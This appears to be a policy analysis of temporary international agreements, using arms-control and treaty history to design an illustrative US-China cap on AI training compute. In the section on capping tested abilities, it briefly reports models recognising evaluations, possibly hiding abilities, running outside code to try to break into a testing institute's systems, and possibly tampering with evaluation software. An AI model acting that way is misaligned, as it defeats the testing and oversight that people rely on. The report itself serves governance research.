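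The interim deal with Iran was much harder to get around because it limited several routes to a bomb. These limits required daily inspections, which the Soviet Union would never have accepted in 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons entirely but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union continued its weapons program in secret.

### Limits that outlived their end dates

The test moratorium lasted 20 months after Eisenhower's promise ran out, and the superpowers observed missile limits for nine years after the freeze expired. Each government complied on condition that the other did. In 1959 the Soviet Union said it would not test until another country did. As Time observed, the United States then had to either test first and risk bad publicity or leave the halt in place. In 1985 Reagan added a condition to the missile limits, that the Soviet Union actively pursue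 arms reductions at talks in Geneva, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

The missile limits lasted longer partly because satellites would have seen new silos long before they were finished. A government could prepare a nuclear test series with much less warning, as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

Iran kept to its main limits for about a year after the United States left the comprehensive deal, while it still hoped for trade with Europe. New START's limits may also still hold informally, but only Russia has promised to observe them. In November 2026 the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), an alliance of Russia and several neighbours, expressed regret that Russia's proposal to preserve them had failed, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

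### Who gained from delay

A party content with the existing terms could wait without losing much. The United States was in that position during the Intelsat talks, and so were the officials who ran the 2014 funding pause.

A party could also use the time to prepare, as the Soviet Union did during the test moratorium. In a 1961 statement published by the American Presidency Project, the White House accused it of abandoning serious negotiations so that it would be free to test. The missile freeze had a less obvious winner. The United States began with a large lead in warheads, but the Soviet Union narrowed that lead while keeping more launchers.

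Neither side gained much from delay under the interim deal with Iran. Iran could not expand its programme, and the other governments kept most of their sanctions but had to go on releasing money. That balance probably helped the talks succeed.

Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up more by joining an agreement that is hard to leave, so it will want a larger share of the benefits or an easier exit, such as a sunset clause. For AI, the United States might expect its lead to grow as AI speeds up research, while China might expect to catch up once it makes enough advanced chips. If both expect to be stronger in five years, both will want an easy exit and neither will offer much for a renewal.

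### Why states choose limited terms

End dates are common in international law. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, concluded between 1925 and 2004, most of which had a limited term. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) puts the share at over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

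One team of researchers judged how uncertain each agreement's future was, and another recorded the agreement's terms. Uncertainty counted as high if events could greatly change who gained, or if nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. Sixty percent of the agreements in the sample had high uncertainty, and these were more likely than the rest to have an end date. A cap on AI would meet both conditions for high uncertainty.

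In 1962, coffee exporters had to divide the world market into quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted flexibility. A limited term let both groups sign. The members renegotiated the quotas three times, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos concludes that the length of one agreement is a poor guide to how long cooperation lasts.

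*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models parties that learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains and then renegotiate it. For example, two countries might be considering a ten-year cap that would bring them a combined 4 points a year compared with having no cap. There is an even chance that the first country would gain 6 a year while the second lost 2, and an even chance of the reverse. They would find out which during the first five years. Each country's possible totals over ten years are as follows.

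| | If the cap suits it | If the cap suits its rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year cap with fixed terms | +60 | −20 | +20 |
| Five-year cap, then a new one with equal gains | +40 | 0 | +20 |
| The same, if renegotiation costs each side 3 | +37 | −3 | +17 |

A cautious government would refuse a deal that might leave it 20 points worse off but could accept one under which it would at worst break even. The shorter term removes the risk of a loss without reducing the average gain. Even a small loss from renegotiating brings some of that risk back. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) similarly reports that states use end dates more when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk, and less when renegotiating is burdensome.

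The equal split in the second row depends on the cap ending by default after five years. The losing country would let it lapse, so the winning country has to offer better terms to keep any of the gains. If the cap continued by default, the winning country could refuse to change it, and the losing country would again face a total of −20.

Renewal can also fail because one country's prospects without the cap have improved. Suppose the first country finds it could now gain 8 points a year without the cap. The cap gives the two countries only 4 points a year in total, so the second would have to accept a loss of at least 4 points a year to keep the first in the agreement. It might do so if it feared an open race more, but few governments could defend such a bargain at home.

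Setting an end date also seems to shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements from several fields, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. If that ratio applied to Guest's four-year estimate for an AI agreement, an end date might cut the talks to about two years. The reduction could be smaller, because states may choose end dates for agreements that were easier to negotiate anyway.

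### How states arrange their exits

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) examined withdrawal clauses in 142 randomly chosen treaties. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that about 60% had one. That matches the 86 agreements Finke used to judge a four-month notice period, since 86 is 61% of 142. The usual notice period was six or twelve months. More than half of the security agreements had no withdrawal clause.

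Notice periods were longer in agreements where each party could gain by cheating while the others complied. An AI cap would create the same incentive, so this pattern suggests a notice period of more than four months. Finke, however, chose a short period to let members respond to a country outside the agreement.

Some treaties also bar withdrawal for the first few years. These waiting periods were longer where a government might later be tempted to go back on its own commitment. The Paris Agreement on climate change bars countries from giving notice of withdrawal for three years, and the notice period is then a year. Finke notes that the United States decided to leave soon after the agreement entered into force, had to wait, and rejoined soon after its withdrawal took effect. It later gave notice again.

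Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals across 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, affecting only 3.5% of the agreements. Withdrawal is uncommon, but states also threaten it to gain influence. An easy exit encourages more governments to join but gives them less reason to invest in compliance. A government that thought its rival might leave an AI agreement within months would hesitate to open its data centres to inspectors.

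### Permanence and lost pressure

Critics who fear that a stop-gap will become permanent are mostly right when its terms continue by default. The provisional trade agreement lasted 47 years, and the great powers still have their veto at the United Nations. Intelsat avoided this because dissatisfied members could threaten to build their own systems.

Most agreements with an end date had the opposite problem and ended too soon. The missile freeze and New START both expired without a binding replacement, and the comprehensive Iran deal broke down long before its main caps were due to end. Only the interim deal with Iran led directly to a fuller agreement.

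States can later make a temporary agreement permanent. *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts that America's European allies insisted on a 25-year term for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they worried about its effects on their security and economies. The United States had proposed an indefinite treaty and hoped that review conferences would satisfy the doubters. The members extended the treaty indefinitely when the term ended in 1995, after the end date had given them a chance to bargain.

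The partial test ban best supports the fear that an interim agreement will reduce pressure for a comprehensive one. The treaty calmed the public and, according to the National Security Archive, made underground tests routine. The Biological Weapons Convention also left its members with little reason to accept inspections, because the ban was in force even without them.

Pressure to keep negotiating lasted where the first agreement withheld something a party badly wanted. Iran still needed relief from most sanctions, other Intelsat members wanted more votes, and biologists wanted to resume their experiments. The American–Soviet missile freeze kept some pressure on both governments because it left the United States with fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, which Congress would not accept permanently.

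An AI cap would probably calm the public but keep industry impatient. Companies that wanted to train larger models would press governments to relax the cap, but they would also get what they wanted if it expired. They would have no particular reason to support a comprehensive agreement unless larger training runs were allowed only under one.

### How far the evidence goes

Twelve cases are too few to separate the effect of one clause from everything else that was happening. Several also involve the same governments, so the missile freeze and New START, for example, are not independent tests. Historians remember agreements better than failed proposals, so a list of known agreements is weak evidence of how often states try to negotiate an interim agreement and fail.

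The random samples avoid some of these problems but have others. They draw on agreements registered with the United Nations, so they leave out unregistered political commitments such as the interim deal with Iran. Koremenos's sample covers many subjects, and a pattern found in agreements on coffee quotas may be weaker in agreements on weapons. Most of the treaties that Koremenos and Nau studied had only two parties, and Helfer suspects that withdrawal clauses are more common in agreements with more parties.

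The arms control cases are also unusual in how they were monitored. In Koremenos's sample, 63% of disarmament agreements gave an international organisation a monitoring role, but among the nuclear cases compared here, only the two Iran deals did. The United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on their own satellites and instruments, which suited weapons that were large or noisy. Their success in limiting launchers is therefore weak evidence that limits would work on things neither side can count.

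### Where AI breaks the comparison

Governments owned the missiles they froze in 1972 and could stop new construction by order. Most advanced AI chips, however, belong to private companies. A government that agreed to a cap would have to make those companies comply, probably through new laws, while the companies lobbied over the cap's terms. Climate agreements are a closer match, because much of the pollution comes from private activity. By September 2025, according to Finke, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted the emissions plans due in February.

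The companies might not all resist. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. A company that favours slower development can still oppose a cap that helps a competitor.

A breach of an AI cap would be harder to repair than a breach of a missile limit because AI models can be copied. When the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old silos in 1976, it finished the work and returned to the limit. If a developer trained a model above an AI cap, deleting one copy would not show that the breach was over, because other copies could remain elsewhere. The informal restraint that kept missile limits in place after 1977 would also be harder to sustain, since each government could no longer expect to notice a breach in time to respond.

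The largest difference may be how quickly capabilities can grow under a cap. Soviet warheads doubled in the seven years after the missile freeze, although the number of launchers barely changed. MIRI's researchers estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a model trained at the compute limit in the fifth year of a cap could match one that would have needed more than 80 times as much compute in the first year. A cap would probably slow the research behind those gains, but nobody knows by how much.

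Delays to an AI treaty would therefore do more harm. Intelsat's new terms were three years late, but its members had working satellites the whole time. If algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, three years under an unchanged compute cap would allow the equivalent of a 27-fold increase in training compute.

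## An interim AI agreement worked through clause by clause

The agreement below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Its parties are the United States and China, and it uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Clause | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Main cap | no training run above 10^26 FLOP |
| Scheduled change | the limit falls to a third after twelve months |
| Model weights | no publication of new models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP |
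| Research compute | each party reports it, with no limit at first |
| Term | two years |
| Default on expiry | the limit returns to 10^26 FLOP, triples every six months and ends after two years |
| Verification | declared data centres, resident inspectors and tracking of new chips |
| Legal form | binding agreement, applied provisionally from signature |
| Review | a joint report after nine months and a meeting before the scheduled cut |
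| Withdrawal | six months' notice, then the same gradual relaxation |
| Breach | quick disclosure, inspection and a pause in large training runs |

### What to cap

Governments could limit training compute, the abilities that models show in tests, the use of AI to do AI research, or the release of model weights.

| Possible cap | What inspectors could count | What would slip past |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | chips, their speed and the hours they run | better algorithms and data, and longer running of finished models |
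| Tested abilities in biology or cyberattack | scores on agreed tests | abilities that a model hides or testers fail to draw out |
| Automated AI research | compute that developers spend on research | faster research with the same compute |
| Release of weights | published files | theft, private copies and access through a company's own servers |

Training compute is the only one of these that a developer can calculate accurately before a model exists. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second take about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

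The parties would need a rule on what counts towards a model's total training compute. Without one, a developer could train a model up to the limit, then continue in what it called a new run. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. The illustration therefore counts all later training, plus the compute used to train any model that supplies training data. Inspectors would struggle to enforce the rule on training data, because text from a model looks much like any other text.

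A cap on tested abilities would target what governments fear more directly, but the tests are becoming less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In almost every run of one pre-release test, a leading model considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in use, or hide an ability that would block its release.

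Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is, because models sometimes cheat. AISI describes a cyber test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve, in which the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that developers have used models to debug the software that evaluates them, which would give a model with bad aims a chance to tamper with it.

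Testing dangerous abilities is itself risky. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents in a cyber test acted against real people. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. An agreement that required those tests before each release would have delayed new models during the pause.

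If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network without cheating, it has that ability, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Failure to break in is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. The parties could therefore use test results to justify tightening a limit, but not loosening one.

Automated research is hard even to define. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that developers publish different statistics and have no common yardstick. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic would cross its own threshold if it progressed twice as fast as its best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explained the difference.

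METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much Anthropic had accelerated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate was roughly twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold, while the company said only that it "may imminently" do so. Two rival governments would find it even harder to agree on whether a threshold had been crossed.

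They would also see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative. An American company would be unlikely to show a Chinese inspector evidence that it would not let METR publish.

Compute for research is easier to count. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Tadepalli argues that it accounts for much of the speed-up and that rules should restrict it. METR had tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts the share below half. The argument uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

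(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI quadrupled the labour and developers quadrupled the compute to match, progress would be four times as fast. If compute were frozen instead, the same increase in labour would still make progress about 2.1 times as fast.

Capping only training runs could speed up software progress, because a developer that could no longer do its largest runs might use the spare chips for experiments. By the same formula, doubling its research compute would make software progress about 37% faster. The illustrative agreement requires the parties to report research compute from the start but does not limit it, because inspectors would first have to learn to distinguish experiments from work for customers.

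A ban on releasing weights would need very little inspection, because releases are public. It would also suit a temporary agreement, because it would delay a step that nobody can reverse. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, so a thief could carry away weights of that size on an ordinary drive.

The burden would fall heavily on China, because its companies publish many of the best open models. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still allow models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but China would probably want something in return for accepting it.

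### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed cap allows *g*^*T* times as much effective compute after *T* years. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

| *g* | Time for effective compute to double | Increase after 2 years | Increase after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 4 times | 32 times |
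| 3 | 7.6 months | 9 times | 243 times |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 36 times | 7,776 times |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 60 | 2 months | 3,600 times | about 780 million times |

MIRI's draft treaty assumed a value of about 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was about 10, with an 80% chance that it was between 2 and 50. The estimates vary widely because many developers keep their training compute secret and because benchmarks become too easy before researchers can track them for long.

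The highest value in the table comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. This value measures how quickly the compute needed to match other models' existing abilities falls. Distillation makes catching up easier, so the figure may be too high for two leaders that face the same limit.

Progress may also have accelerated since those estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026 the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Those figures reflect both larger training runs and better software, so they do not yield a new value of *g*. But if the pace of software progress alone doubled, *g* would be squared, so a value of 3 would become 9.

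Automated research could push it higher still. Tadepalli simulated AI research with no growth in compute or human staff, and the research kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The outcome depended most on the rate of efficiency gains, which is the quantity researchers know least about.

A cap could itself slow those gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 could have come from two innovations that help more as training runs grow. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers that cannot train larger models would miss these extra gains.

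*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which progress depends on compute for both training and experiments. In that model, if growth in compute halved, so would growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But Epoch AI notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A compute cap would do little to prevent improvements from better data.

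Even a weakening cap would make a large difference. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If *g* is 3, effective compute would grow 225-fold in two years without a cap and ninefold with one. If *g* is 10, it would grow 2,500-fold without a cap and 100-fold with one. The cap reduces growth by a factor of 25 in both cases, because it stops growth in raw compute but not in efficiency.

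### Yearly cuts or reviews

To hold AI abilities steady, the parties would have to lower the limit as fast as efficiency improved. They could schedule the cuts in advance or review the limit whenever efficiency had improved by an agreed factor.

Cutting the limit to a third each year would roughly hold abilities steady if *g* were 3. If *g* were 10, effective compute at the limit would still more than triple each year. If *g* were 2, it would fall by a third each year, making the limit tighter than the parties intended. A schedule has the advantage of requiring no further consent and no measurement of *g*.

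However, a lower limit is harder to verify because smaller hidden clusters can reach it. It would take about 3,200 chips running for a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about 1,100 to reach a third of that.

A review would use evidence of how fast efficiency was actually improving. If the parties met each time effective compute doubled, they would meet every 7.6 months at a *g* of 3 and every 3.6 months at a *g* of 10. Officials would barely finish one review before the next. If the parties met each time it quadrupled, they would have about 15 months between reviews at a *g* of 3 and about 7 months at a *g* of 10.

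Someone would also have to measure the increase. A joint team could record the least training compute that any developer needed to reach a given score on a fixed set of tasks. But developers would have to reveal their most efficient methods, which are valuable secrets. A party that wanted the cap to weaken could withhold its developers' methods, dispute the result, or accept the measurement and still refuse to lower the limit.

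The illustration therefore lowers the limit once, to a third of its original level after a year, and the parties can change this cut only if both agree. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the cut would be too small to hold abilities steady. Barnett thinks governments would probably also need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The illustration leaves out such restrictions because they would take much longer to negotiate and verify, so it could slow the growth of dangerous abilities but not stop it.

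### The chips that pile up

Companies would keep buying chips to serve customers even if training were capped. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

A developer that has 100,000 chips when the agreement starts and triples its stock each year would have 900,000 after two years. If the cap then lapsed, the developer could complete a run of about 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP in the next hundred days, 78 times the original limit. If efficiency had improved ninefold by then, the resulting model would match one that would have needed 700 times the original limit when the agreement began.

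After five years at the same rates, the developer would have about 24 million chips. Its first hundred-day run would be 2,100 times the original limit, or about 510,000 times counting the gain in efficiency. Chipmakers might not sustain that growth that long, and a cap would remove one reason to buy chips, but a longer term still makes the possible surge much larger.

The size of the jump matters because nobody would have studied the models in between. Without an agreement, the developer would probably have trained several generations of larger models in those years and had a chance to find problems in each.

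The parties could also limit chip purchases and check chips at the factory, but that would restrict ordinary AI use, and engineers could still design larger runs in advance. It would be easier to limit how quickly developers could use the chips after the end date.

### Three ways to end the term

The table compares three defaults for the same developer. Under the first, the cap lapses and only the developer's chips limit a hundred-day run. Under the second, the cap stays at its second-year level until both parties agree to change it. Under the third, the cap relaxes gradually, as in the illustration.

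| Time after the end date | Lapse | Automatic extension | Gradual relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 8 × 10^27 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 months | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1 year | 2.3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 2 years | 7 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^27 |

A doubtful legislature will most easily accept an agreement that lapses by default, but a government that wants the cap to end can then get its way by refusing every successor. Automatic extension gives the same advantage to a government that wants to keep the cap indefinitely. It also gives both parties a reason to hesitate before signing, since withdrawal is the only way either can be sure of getting out.

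Gradual relaxation gives neither government everything it wants, so both would have a reason to negotiate. A government that favours larger models would have to wait two years after the end date for training runs of the size that a lapse would have allowed at once. A cautious government would face a limit that rose every six months. Researchers would also have time to study each larger generation of models before the next.

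The disadvantage is that inspections would have to continue for another two years to enforce a limit that would matter less and less. The schedule could also be wrong, because tripling the limit every six months is too fast if safety research has stalled and too slow if researchers have solved the main problems.

The interim agreement would run for four years, the time Oliver Guest estimates the United States and China would need to negotiate a full agreement. But a strict cap between only two parties should not last much longer than two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if those two stopped without constraining anyone else, the next closest developers would probably catch up in a couple of years. The parties would therefore have to bring in other countries during the first term or let the limit rise.

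### What inspectors could check, and when

Checks that use inspectors, records and satellites could start soonest, while those that need new technology would take longest to set up. The timings below are judgements based on how far researchers have developed each method.

| Measure | When it could start | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of large data centres, compared with satellite images and power use | within months | secret and military sites |
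| Inspectors stationed at declared sites | within months | fear of spying |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | within months | chips already sold |
| Switching off chips while the other party watches | within months | customers lose the use of them |
| Location checks built into chips | years | only new chips would have them |
| Built-in checks that a chip is not training a banned model | years | attacks by governments |
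| Proof that every copy of a model is gone | no known method | copies are easy to make and hide |

The best chips come from very few factories and mostly sit in large data centres, so the first three measures could cover most of what matters without new inventions. MIRI's draft likewise starts by giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring.

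The built-in checks exist only as prototypes and demonstrations, according to Barnett, and would have to withstand attacks by governments. They would mainly make the agreement less burdensome. If a chip could prove that it was running only an approved model, its owner would not have to show inspectors everything the chip was doing.

A high limit makes rough verification more acceptable to inspectors. Under the illustrative agreement, they would look for hidden clusters of a few thousand chips in the first year and about a thousand in the second. Under MIRI's much lower limit, they would have to find clusters of 16 chips.

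Detecting violations would still be difficult. If smugglers have taken at least 100,000 advanced chips into China, as MIRI's researchers estimate, a tenth of them in one undeclared building could reach the original limit in less than four months. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors could not assume that small clusters were harmless. Each government would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies as well as inspections.

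Military data centres would be the hardest sites to open to inspectors. The parties could exempt a fixed number of chips for military use and monitor only the buildings' power supply. Each would have to accept that the other might secretly train a model there, so the exemption would have to be too small for a training run at the limit. About 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

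### Legal form and review

The illustration uses a binding agreement that the US Congress could approve by simple majorities in both houses, as it did the missile freeze of 1972. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A political commitment could start within days, but a later president could abandon it just as quickly, and it would give neither government new power over private companies.

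Provisional application would put the limits into effect at signature. It would not give governments new power over private companies, though, and a US president cannot promise to use powers that American law does not provide. Before signing, both governments would need the legal authority to stop a training run.

The contrast between Intelsat and the United Nations suggests that an agreement needs to specify who will write a review as well as when it is due. In the illustrative agreement, a technical group with equal numbers of members from each party would report after nine months on efficiency gains, chip stocks, research compute and serious incidents. Ministers would meet before the end of the first year. If they reached no agreement, the scheduled cut would go ahead.

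After 15 months, each party would have to give the other a full draft of a comprehensive agreement. Each government would then have to take a position on inspections and the future limit, which would make it harder to keep offering only vague support for further talks. A reluctant government could still submit terms it knew the other would reject.

### Withdrawal and the response to a breach

Finke's four-month notice period reflects how quickly an outsider could build a data centre, which is less relevant to a party that already has its chips. A developer with 900,000 chips could reach the original limit in about 31 hours once the notice period ended. The illustration uses six months, which is common in treaties, and keeps all limits and inspections in force during that time.

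Withdrawal also must not let a government skip the gradual relaxation of limits. If withdrawal ended all limits, a government could give notice 18 months into the agreement and be free of them on the end date. The illustration therefore applies the same rising limits after a withdrawal. This would slow the parties' response if an outsider began to overtake them, so they would need the option of raising the limit early by joint consent.

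The clause would mainly let the other government recognize a breach and decide how to respond before the first very large run finished, since no clause could physically force a great power to keep to that schedule.

Responses to a breach usually range from sanctions to a referral to the UN Security Council, as Finke notes. Both parties here could veto any action by the Council, so they would need a procedure of their own:

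1. A party that discovers a run above the limit stops it and tells the other within three days.
2. Inspectors visit within two weeks, and the chips stay off until they have finished.
3. If the run was more than 20% over the limit, the party responsible stops all runs above 10^25 FLOP for six months.
4. If it refuses, the other party may suspend its own limits.

The 20% margin allows for honest counting mistakes, since even a small one could otherwise end the agreement. Developers would probably treat the limit plus the margin as the real limit, so negotiators should set the official limit slightly lower than they otherwise would.

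The last step is a poor remedy because it responds to one dangerous model by permitting another. Withholding economic benefits would be safer. If the agreement included tariff cuts or other benefits, the parties could release them in instalments, as in the interim deal with Iran, and withhold the rest after a breach. The benefits would have to be large, since a government might value a lead in advanced AI far more than a few months of lower tariffs.

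Neither penalty would remove the model, and according to Barnett, verifying that a model has been deleted is an unsolved problem. It is therefore better to stop a run before it crosses the limit. Developers could give 30 days' notice of any run above 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors could read the chips' records during the run. A cluster of 100,000 chips would go from 80% of the limit to the limit in less than two and a half days, so inspectors would need daily access and the authority to halt the run immediately.
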